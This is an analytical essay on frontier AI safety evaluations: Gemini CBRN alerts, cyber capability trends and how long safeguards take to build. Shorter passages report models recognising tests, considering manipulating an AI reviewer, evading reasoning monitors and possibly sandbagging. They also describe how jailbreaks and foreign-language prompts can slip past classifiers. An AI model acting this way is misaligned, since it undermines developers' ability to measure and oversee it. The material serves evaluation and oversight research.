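A score depends on how hard the testers try as well as on the model. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a challenge in one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 2 per cent chance per attempt, a model has an 18 per cent chance of solving the challenge in 10 attempts, 64 per cent in 50 and 87 per cent in 100. Given twelve such challenges, the same model would solve about two with 10 attempts at each, eight with 50 and ten with 100.

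Google DeepMind has varied the number of attempts it gives each model. By the time of the Gemini 3 Pro report, it had given the Gemini 2.0 models 10 to 30 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro 75, Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 200. It raised the number for newer models to catch abilities that succeed only rarely. An older model that got 10 attempts may therefore have been closer to the alert than its score suggested.

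Gemini 3 Pro also had longer attempts than the earlier models, along with a web search tool, a tool for reading long files and a way to run Python on Windows. The company acknowledged that these changes rule out a strict comparison, but it preferred to measure its newest model as accurately as possible. For an alert this is the right priority, because the newest model is the one most likely to be dangerous, but it makes the speed of progress harder to estimate. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 hard challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 6. Extra attempts can't explain the difference, since the older model had more attempts. The new tools and longer attempts may explain part of it, and the report doesn't separate their effect from the improvement in the model.

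Further training can draw out more of a model's capability than prompts and tools do. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) compared its general Flash models with 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version for security work. The test, from Google's Big Sleep team, measures how often a model finds serious, well-hidden flaws in complex software such as the Chrome and Safari browsers. With one attempt per task and no safety guardrails, the cyber version "significantly surpassed" both 3.5 Flash and the newer 3.6 Flash. Someone who stole the weights of a general model could try to specialise it too, and a test of the general model alone would then underestimate the danger.

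Errors can also arise when the tested model differs slightly from the released one. Google DeepMind tested a preliminary version of Deep Think with a slightly different prompt and settings, and judged that the differences didn't matter. The outside groups that examined Gemini 2.5 Pro tested only an early version.

Faulty test software can also lower a score. If a tool crashes, the model fails a challenge it might have solved. For Gemini 3 Pro, staff checked a sample of the records, partly by hand and partly with Gemini's help. The automated part looked for twelve kinds of failure, including error messages from the test software and problems with calling tools.

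### Scores from a dozen challenges

Each of the twelve hard challenges is worth more than 8 percentage points, so one lucky success or badly designed task can noticeably change the result. If the twelve were a random sample of all professional-level tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a model that scored 6 out of 12 would run from about 21 to 79 per cent. With a random sample of 13 end-to-end attacks, a model that could complete one in ten of all such attacks would still score zero about a quarter of the time.

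Experts chose the challenges to represent important skills, rather than sampling them at random. This makes a small set more informative than the calculation implies, but it also adds uncertainty, because other experts might have chosen differently. The August 2025 revision gives a rough idea of how much the choice matters. After Google DeepMind made "a few" challenges more realistic, a more capable model solved two fewer hard ones than its predecessor had in June. The original tasks had probably made Gemini 2.5 Pro look more useful to an attacker than it was.

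That error would tend to produce a false alarm, while weak elicitation tends to produce a missed alarm. The two errors may partly cancel out, but developers can't rely on that. A developer that knew the size of each error could allow for both when setting the buffer.

### Models that recognise a test

All these errors can occur even when the model is trying to succeed. A model that knows it is being tested could also do badly on purpose, for instance to avoid restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging.

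Gemini 3 Pro sometimes recognised that its environment was artificial. In one test, it noticed that an email it had just sent was timestamped two hours later than the time in its instructions, reasoned that this might be a quirk of a simulation, and continued with the task. In another, it considered whether the reviewer was a language model that it could manipulate. Google DeepMind also found at least one example of test awareness in the model's outputs from training, which concerned the company because a model that notices oversight during training may be more likely to learn to sandbag.

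The company ran automated checks for sandbagging in every risk domain. For AI research and misalignment, staff also reviewed records by hand and found further signs of test awareness but no sandbagging. Experts also reviewed the cyber results, but mainly to judge how capable the model was. A model that fails on purpose with some skill leaves much the same record as one that tries and fails.

Later models understand their situation better. Three of Google DeepMind's situational awareness tests require a model to notice and deal with features of its own setup, such as a limit on the length of its answers. No earlier model could solve them consistently, but Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode succeeded almost every time. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reports that Argon is much more aware of tests than earlier models were, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its results.

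The best evidence about sandbagging comes from a model's written reasoning, provided that the reasoning is honest. Google DeepMind rated 99.98 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning records as comprehensible and 99.85 per cent as informative about the model's answers. Argon's reasoning is also readable by default, according to Mowshowitz, but the model can often evade monitoring when it has a reason to. Evading monitoring makes it worse at hard tasks. This gives some protection against a model trying to solve a difficult problem in secret, but not against one deliberately failing a test, because failing doesn't require it to perform well.

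## Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

Google DeepMind announced its first alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk on 1 August 2025, in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In the same document, the company wrote that it could not rule out that the model had already reached the danger level, and described the safeguards it had put in place. By November it had redefined the danger level and concluded that Deep Think had never reached it. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, didn't set off the alert.

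### The danger level in August 2025

The alert warned of a critical capability level (CCL) called CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model reached this level if it could significantly help a "low-resourced actor" with dual-use scientific protocols, which are procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. The help had to produce "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event", compared with what the same actor could do without generative AI. The definition contained no number, so experts had to judge what was substantial. The cyber level in force at the time, by contrast, specified a tenfold cut in costs.

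Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests because Deep Think differed so much from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models the company had already assessed. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, for instance, Deep Think scored 60.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6 per cent. The CBRN testers tested the model before the company added the new safeguards.

### Fifteen experts and an alert

Google DeepMind used three outside sets of multiple-choice questions, covering troubleshooting in virology, practical biology such as laboratory protocols and cloning, and knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on all three sets. The company uses these questions mainly to rule out dangerous capabilities, because a model that can answer them may still lack much of what an attack requires.

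Experts also graded the model's written answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The questions ranged from ones a layperson might ask to ones that few people without a PhD and years of experience could answer. Google DeepMind had no such questions on chemical weapons, so it relied on outside testers for those. Deep Think often gave more detail than earlier models, and some of its answers were precise enough that someone might be able to act on them. But it didn't consistently help with every step where an attacker would be likely to get stuck.

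The most important evidence came from red-teaming, in which experts play the part of an attacker. Google DeepMind chose scenarios that had looked worrying in its routine tests, and asked eight internal and seven external experts to work through everything a poorly resourced attacker would need to do. The experts then estimated how much the model would increase the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that in some parts of the process the model would help substantially more than web searches.

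Google DeepMind named this exercise, together with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason for declaring the alert. The decision therefore depended more on expert judgement than on any single score, and a different panel might have reached a different verdict. Version 3.1 of the framework, which explicitly allowed CBRN alerts to draw on expert assessments, came eight months later. The company didn't publish the experts' estimates or explain how much uplift would trigger an alert.

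Independent groups that tested earlier Gemini models found that the models could not turn their knowledge into complete, error-free instructions. Interim results for Deep Think showed better planning and some specific, usable technical help. The groups also found mistakes that only an expert would notice, which are a serious obstacle for non-expert attackers.

### What Google DeepMind claimed

The company stated that Deep Think had enough knowledge of certain stages of certain CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold. It could not yet rule out that the model had also reached the CCL, and said it needed further study to determine this. It did not claim that the model was dangerous, and it noted that real attacks are prone to failure and require specialised skills and restricted materials.

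An alert is supposed to go off while a model is still clearly below the critical capability level (CCL). In this case the experts couldn't tell whether the model had only reached the alert threshold or had already reached the CCL, which suggests their uncertainty was at least as large as the safety buffer between the two.

### The safeguards on launch day

Google DeepMind responded as if the model had reached the CCL. It wrote the safety case its rules required at that level, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch.

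The safeguards included changes to the model and the systems around it, meant to block help with CBRN attacks. The company also limited how much each person could use the model. An automated system reviewed usage and flagged possible misuse, and human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, examined the flagged conversations. The reviewers could recommend action against abusive accounts, such as disabling them. Red teams also kept trying to get around the safeguards, including with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals.

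The monitoring ran offline, so it could be slower and more thorough than a filter that checks answers before users see them, but it couldn't stop a harmful reply from reaching the user. Google DeepMind reasoned that developing a CBRN weapon would take a long time and many interactions with the model, each giving the safeguards another chance to catch the attacker. This argument is weaker if an attacker needs help with only one difficult step or spreads the questions over several accounts.

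The company didn't publish the safety case or any measure of how often the safeguards failed. It reported that Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests and scored 9.9 per cent worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of following instructions safely. It didn't attribute either problem to the CBRN safeguards.

Google DeepMind already met the security level its framework recommended for this CCL, level 2 on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND, so security was the easiest part of the response. It later explained that the attackers who would gain most from such a model were unlikely to be able to steal it. In April 2026 it raised the recommendation to level 2+, and a company that had only just met the 2025 standard would have needed time to meet the new one.

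### How much warning the alert gave

If Deep Think had really been at the CCL, the alert would have given no lead time, because the first model to set it off would itself have been dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had reported on six weeks earlier, had not set off the CBRN alert, so capabilities would have gone from below the alert threshold to the CCL between two assessments of models from the same family.

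Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed when it tested Deep Think, when it noticed the alert or when it started work on the safeguards. According to the model card, the safeguards were "planned" and the red-teaming followed early signals from routine tests, so some staff probably knew of the problem well before 1 August. The card doesn't give enough detail to work out how many weeks before.

The publication date of a safety report is not a reliable sign of when the company learned what is in it. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a safety report, which critics saw as a breach of promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published the detailed report in June, almost three months after the launch.

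The model card would be the same under any of three accounts of what happened. Staff may have noticed the CBRN alert in the spring, spent months building safeguards and delayed the launch until they were ready, in which case the alert served its purpose. Or they may already have had most of the system, since monitoring and account enforcement also work against hackers and Google had been dealing with its cyber alert since at least June. They would then have done little more in response to the CBRN alert than adapt that system. Or the alert may have come only weeks before the launch, and the team worked very quickly.

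A company that withholds a model until its safeguards are finished will always have them ready at launch, however late the alert came. Before launch, the main danger is theft of the model's weights, and Google DeepMind's security already met its own standard. A very short lead time would therefore have done little harm in this case, but it could have done much more harm if Google DeepMind had also needed to improve its security.

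### The November reversal

Google DeepMind wrote in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met" by Deep Think. It didn't publish the analysis or its date. It also didn't specify whether the analysis used the original definition of the CCL or a new one that the company introduced on 22 September, seven weeks after the alert.

Under the new definition, a model reaches the level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in certain reference scenarios, and this uplift leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". The new definition covers a wider group of possible attackers, which makes the level easier to reach. It also refers to expected damage in the world, whereas the old definition referred to an attacker's ability.

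Expected harm depends on how often people try to carry out an attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success would do. If the model doesn't change the number of attempts or the damage, the additional expected harm is

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of success without and with the model, and *H* is the harm from one success. The table uses invented figures, with 10 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths from each success.

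| Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Change in the attacker's chance | Additional expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | Doubled | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | Doubled | 100 |

An assessor who looked at expected harm would be far more worried about the second case than the first, even though the relative increase in ability is the same in both. This is a good argument for the new definition, since the purpose of a danger level is to prevent harm. But an assessment of expected harm depends heavily on the chance of success without the model, which the experts had disagreed about in the summer. In November, Google DeepMind described its estimates of harm as "highly uncertain" because there was so little data.

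### A newer model below the alert

Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert under the revised framework, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on the practical biology questions, especially those about cloning. The two models did not differ significantly on the virology test.

The red-teaming results were very different from those for Deep Think. Experts compared the model's help at each stage of an attack with a short summary of what someone could find on the internet. They found minimal uplift in all four CBRN domains. In the biological, chemical and radiological domains, the model mostly saved time by summarising public information, and its instructions lacked detail. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable but contained little that wasn't already on the web.

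Outside testers reached similar conclusions. For chemical and biological risks, they found that the model could save trained users time but was of little use to less trained users and sometimes made them do worse. For radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, and judged its answers too incomplete to provide significant uplift.

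Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised controlled trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The trial compared what novices could do in a real laboratory if they had access to language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with what other novices could do using only the internet. A trial like this can measure the gap between knowing a procedure and carrying it out. However, it tested an older model than Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind cited the results as a useful signal but gave no figures.

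The new definition alone doesn't explain the change in the red-teaming results, because both panels compared a model with the web. The first panel found substantial uplift at some stages, while the second found minimal uplift from a newer model that was at least as good on the multiple-choice tests. The second panel may have used harder scenarios or a better summary of what is already online, or the first may have been too pessimistic. Google DeepMind didn't explain the difference.

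Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution, which limited the practical effect of the reversal, although the company was no longer responding to an active alert. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework would have allowed it to relax them because Gemini 3 Pro was below every CCL.

### Gemini 4 Argon

For almost a year, Google continued to place its models below the danger level. In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that the company would not launch a model that reached a CCL without appropriate safeguards, and that no model had reached one (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*).

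The October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon was less reassuring. According to its summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model without safeguards was "approaching" the CBRN CCL for biological information risks. The company used the same ambiguous wording for Argon's cyber abilities.

| Date of report | Model | Definition of the CCL | Alert | CCL |
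|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Attacker's ability | Reached | Not ruled out |
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, later analysis | Not specified | Reached in August | Not reached |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Expected harm | Not reached | Not reached |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Expected harm | Not mentioned in the summary | May be approaching |

If Argon was the first model to reach the CCL, the lead time from the Deep Think alert was about 14 months. That count is generous, because Google had since found that a newer model was below the alert. Under the new definition, the alert can't have gone off before the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, so the lead time was at most about 11 months. If no model between Gemini 3 Pro and Argon set off the alert, there was no lead time. The safeguards were ready because Google had kept them after the first alert,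 even though it had decided that Deep Think was not dangerous.

Google DeepMind covers the safeguards in more depth for Argon than it did for Deep Think. The Argon report has separate sections on how much CBRN misuse the safeguards cover, how well they resist jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological harm, and whether the model recognised the CBRN tests or deliberately did badly on them. Google restricted Argon's first release because of its cyber abilities, but The Indian Express reported that paying customers would soon get access. The biological safeguards will then have to work for a much larger group of users.

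### A better measure or a moved threshold

Flynn and colleagues explained that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions to pick out the threats that warrant the strictest governance and safeguards. They wanted the response to be proportionate to the severity of the risk. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, the company added that its new method assesses real-world harm more directly, whereas the old one focused mainly on what a model can do in isolation.

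A suspicious reader could conclude that Google raised the threshold because a model had reached it. The company changed the definition seven weeks after the alert, and the next flagship model didn't trigger the alert despite scoring at least as well as the earlier one on the biology tests. The change also gave Google more freedom, since it would need to write fewer safety cases.

But Google changed the cyber definition in the same way on the same day, and Gemini 3 Pro still set off the cyber alert. So if Google was trying to get rid of inconvenient alerts, it didn't get rid of that one. It also kept the safeguards, which are probably the most expensive part of an alert. And it didn't raise the level too high for models to approach, because a year later it could not rule out that Argon was approaching that level.

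The new definition is probably a better measure and is probably harder to meet. The word "sharpened" suggests that Google meant the level to cover fewer cases. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a tracked capability level for CBRN, which suggests that it saw a need to cover dangers below the new CCL. A model like Deep Think might belong at that tracked level, but Google hasn't published an assessment of Deep Think against either new level.

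Google could have avoided much of the suspicion by assessing Gemini 3 Pro under both definitions. If the model had fallen below the alert under the old definition too, the change would not have mattered. If it had set off the old alert but not the new one, readers would have known that the result depended on the new definition and could have judged the reasons for the change.

### What outsiders can check

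Outsiders can compare the two definitions, the dates and the results on the public benchmarks, but they can't check where the alert was set, what the experts estimated or why Google changed its mind about Deep Think. Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that readers should be able to follow a company's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the risk that remains. Without that reasoning, they get only a summary of the company's judgement, as they did when Google published its revised conclusion about Deep Think without the analysis behind it.

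Google said it withheld the scenarios because a detailed account of how a model might help with a biological attack could itself help an attacker. That is a good reason, but it hardly applies to the date on which staff noticed the alert, the range of the experts' estimates or the names of the outside testers. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the Gemini 3 report objected that Google had not named the testers, and suggested that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts when a model is released, even if their full reports took longer.

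## How fast models cross the gap

A safety buffer is a gap in capability, so the time it gives a developer depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a developer sets its alert at the ability to complete hacking tasks that take an expert one hour, and puts the danger level at eight-hour tasks. Models would cross this buffer in two years at the pace the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025, but in 14 months at the pace it estimated in February 2026.

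### What a doubling of task length means

AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI, had studied more than 30 models by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's cyber tests include self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.

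AISI then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, called its time horizon. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A model with a horizon of 32 minutes can do tasks twice as long with the same reliability, but that doesn't make it twice as dangerous. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes. It also only roughly predicts whether a model will succeed at a given task, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

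If horizons grow by doubling at a steady rate, the time it takes to cross a buffer is

doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ alert threshold)

The time models take to get from the alert threshold to the danger level depends on the ratio between the two, not the difference in hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, models take more than nine months to get from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks, but only about two months to get from eight hours to eleven, though both gaps are three hours. Each time a developer raises its alert threshold but keeps the same gap in hours, it leaves itself less time.

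### The measured speed

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Two other datasets give similar results. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software engineering, a broader skill that overlaps with hacking. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found that offensive cyber ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, as The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019.

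| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from one-hour to eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times | 24 months |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 17 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 14 months |
| METR data, since late 2024 | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 13 months |

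Two models that AISI tested after February, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either of its trends predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

It also couldn't measure precisely how far above the trend they were. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Because the newest models solve nearly all of the longest tasks, the estimates of speed are least certain for these models, which developers most need to know about.

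### Progress in biology

In biology and chemistry, AISI compares models with human experts. On its question sets, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. AISI reports that models have since far surpassed PhD-level expertise in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. It has also seen models improve considerably at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, gives a figure for the pace of progress in cyber but not in biology or chemistry. According to the announcement, models beat PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests and help non-experts succeed at lab work that was previously out of their reach.

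None of these results is a doubling time. A score on a question set can't keep doubling because it can't go above 100 per cent, and AISI cautions that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as useful as a PhD researcher in the lab. A closer equivalent to the cyber series would track the length or difficulty of the lab procedures novices can complete with each new model. That would require repeated laboratory trials with people, in which an experiment can take days or weeks, whereas a hacking model can check within seconds whether an attack has worked.

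A developer with an alert for biological risk can't assume that the cyber figure applies, because the two abilities may improve at different rates. Models have overtaken experts at answering questions, but the developer can't tell from this how many months remain before a novice could use a model to do serious harm.

### When one release passes both levels

A doubling time is an average over many models, and the gain from one model to the next can be much larger than that average. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the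 attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Suppose a developer had set its alert at an average of 20 steps, and its danger level at finishing the attack in at least one attempt out of ten. Opus 4.6 would have been below both levels and Mythos Preview above both, so the alert would have gone off the same day the developer found that it had a dangerous model. Finishing this attack isn't a realistic danger level, because the simulated network was weakly defended and unmonitored. But the same thing can happen whenever the alert and danger level are closer together than the jump from one model to the next. More frequent tests would help only if the developer had something in between to test, such as a partly trained version of the new model.

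The size of the jump also depends on what the developer counts. The average number of steps rose by six, while the share of finished attacks rose from zero to 30 per cent.

A later test showed an even larger jump. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed every attempt, as AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A typical successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

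Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was there to respond, and a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. These differences make it harder to say how dangerous the Astra models are, but they don't explain why Astra succeeded and Sol failed, provided that Sol had the same advantages.

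Tests on real software also showed a large difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, found that Astra discovered and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

### Whether developers can forecast the jumps

Anthropic and Google DeepMind once used sixfold buffers, which relied on the assumption that dangerous capabilities grow fairly smoothly with the scale of training. If they do, a developer can estimate when a model will reach a dangerous level. Mowshowitz was wary of this assumption, which fails for any ability that appears only at larger scale.

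Some evidence points to smooth growth. When AISI left out any single model released before Mythos Preview, its 4.7-month estimate moved only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend didn't depend on one unusual result. The similar figure for software engineering suggests that hacking ability improves roughly in step with more general skills. A developer could then use general benchmarks as a low-effort warning between full tests. Google DeepMind does this as part of its review of new checkpoints.

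A curve that fits past models can still fail to predict the next one. AISI says its trend is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. AISI also plots ability against time, not training scale, so its results don't directly test whether anyone can forecast a dangerous capability from scale.

AISI underestimated AI progress in 2026. It had predicted that no model released that year would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after Mythos Preview, and Zero Energy was solved the first time AISI used it. AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them, cursdeguvernare.ro reported in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times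 in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, AISI wrote that it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow.

Another weakness of general benchmarks as a warning is that a rising average can hide large differences between tasks. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the set. A model's general score could therefore rise by a normal amount while its ability at one dangerous task rose much more, or fell.

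Trends can show roughly how much models will improve over a year or two. They are much less reliable for predicting whether the next release will pass a particular level, which a developer needs to know when it sets an alert. The errors in 2026 were also dangerous, because a developer that relied on AISI's forecasts would have expected more time than it got.

### More computing for the same model

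A model can become more dangerous after the developer has tested it, even if nobody changes it. This can happen if it does more computing on each task. Testers usually limit this computing by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With more tokens, a model can work longer and correct its mistakes, or start again several times.

In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, that sevenfold increase corresponds to about 13 months of progress. Someone who uses twenty times as many tokens can therefore get an ability today that a developer using the lower limit might not expect for another year.

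A low token limit makes models fail tasks they could otherwise finish, starting with the longest, because models need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week of work takes billions. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped its test at 10 million would have seen Mythos Preview finish no attacks, and might have concluded that it was no more dangerous than earlier models.

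The token limit also affects the measured speed, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month trend steepened by that much, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months, and models would go from one-hour to eight-hour tasks in about nine months instead of 14.

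AISI's low limit of 2.5 million makes sense for comparing models over time, because without a limit the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons. But a developer that wants to know whether a model is dangerous should use a much higher limit, because if the score is still rising when the test stops, the result is only a minimum. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models on The Last Ones and a simulated attack on an industrial control system, found no point at which extra computing stopped helping.

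A test that covers everything an attacker could afford today may be too small later, because tokens get cheaper. An attack that was too expensive when the developer tested the model may become affordable while the model is still in use.

Extra computing doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI suggests that the gains are largest in areas such as code and mathematics, where a model can check its own work, and may be smaller where feedback is slow or missing. Advice on laboratory work probably falls into the second group. If so, extra computing would increase biological risk less than cyber risk.

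### New tools and further training

AISI tests models with simple software around them and expects better software to raise their scores. Help Net Security notes that a person steering the model could also improve its results on Zero Energy, but AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

A developer can't test a model with tools that don't exist yet, but it can repeat the tests when better tools appear. This was one purpose of the three-month checks in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Google DeepMind's current rules call for a new full assessment when a version of the model is materially better, so a tool that outsiders build for an existing version may not prompt a new assessment.

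Further training can produce gains within a few weeks or months. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint of the same model. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. Ten attempts are too few to be sure this was a real improvement, since two equally capable checkpoints would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, the industrial control system attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that large jumps in capability don't always require the release of a new model.

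A developer can test each new checkpoint before releasing it, but can't test a stolen copy that someone else has trained further.

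## How long safeguards take to build

In early 2025, Anthropic decided to protect its next flagship model against biological misuse, and it had the safeguards running within about three months. That figure understates how long they took to build, because Anthropic had developed and tested the main component before the decision. The accompanying security upgrade took at least 20 months. These are among the few public figures for engineering time.

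### From threat model to safety case

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes both projects. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was the set of safeguards Anthropic's policy required for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Work on deployment safeguards starts with a threat model, an account of who might misuse the model and how. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists, including some from the consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit SecureBio. They concluded that most of the danger came from long projects in which an attacker would need help repeatedly. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's safeguards across a whole subject, and made less effort to hide single facts that anyone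 can look up.

The developer then needs a policy on what to block. Anthropic sorted uses of its models into prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but related to the threat. It generated artificial requests and answers of each kind and used them to train classifiers. These are separate language models that read the conversation as it happens and block harmful content. A developer can also change how the main model responds. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training the company's models to discuss sensitive biology in general terms and withhold step-by-step laboratory instructions.

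New classifiers usually block some harmless requests, so engineers must reduce these refusals before biologists can use the product. Red teams then try to get past the safeguards, and engineers fix the weaknesses the red teams find. The developer also needs slower monitoring to catch what the classifiers miss, people to review suspicious conversations, and a way to vet customers who need fewer restrictions.

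Finally, the developer writes a safety case and has it reviewed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) serves as the safety case for ASL-3. It describes the threat, the safeguards and the test results, and argues that the safeguards together meet the company's standard. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff assesses the safeguards and advises the leadership, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

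A developer may have to repeat some steps. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. But the share of advanced biology questions in a test set that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent, so more work was needed to reduce wrongful refusals.

### Which steps can overlap

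Developers don't publish a timetable for each step, so the durations in the table are invented. They add up to the four months of engineering time that the hypothetical developer in earlier sections needs.

| Step | Weeks after work starts | Needs the final model? |
|---|---|---|
| Model the threat | 1–3 | No |
| Write the policy on what to block | 4 | No |
| Gather training data | 5–6 | No |
| Train the classifiers | 7 | No |
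| Cut wrongful refusals | 8–9 | No |
| Red-team the safeguards | 10–12 | No |
| Repair weaknesses | 13–14 | No |
| Test the whole system | 15–16 | Yes |
| Finish and review the safety case | 17 | Yes |
| Set up monitoring and human review | 5–16 | No |

The steps add up to 29 weeks of work, but the developer finishes in 17 because it sets up monitoring while it builds the classifiers. If hiring and training reviewers takes 16 weeks instead of 12, the reviewers won't be ready until week 20 and the project will be three weeks late. Building the classifiers faster won't reduce that delay.

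Developers can do most of the technical work on an older model. Before Claude Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic tested its new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by paying outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks. Staff can also draft most of the safety case early and add the last results later.

The final tests have to wait for the new model because safeguards that work on one model may fail on the next. AISI gives the example of an attacker who talks to a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Changes to the safeguards can also make old results unreliable. Anthropic used a public challenge to test classifiers that blocked questions about chemical weapons. The ones it later released were smaller, aimed at biological weapons and designed to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warned that they might be less robust, so it tested them together with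 a release candidate of the new model.

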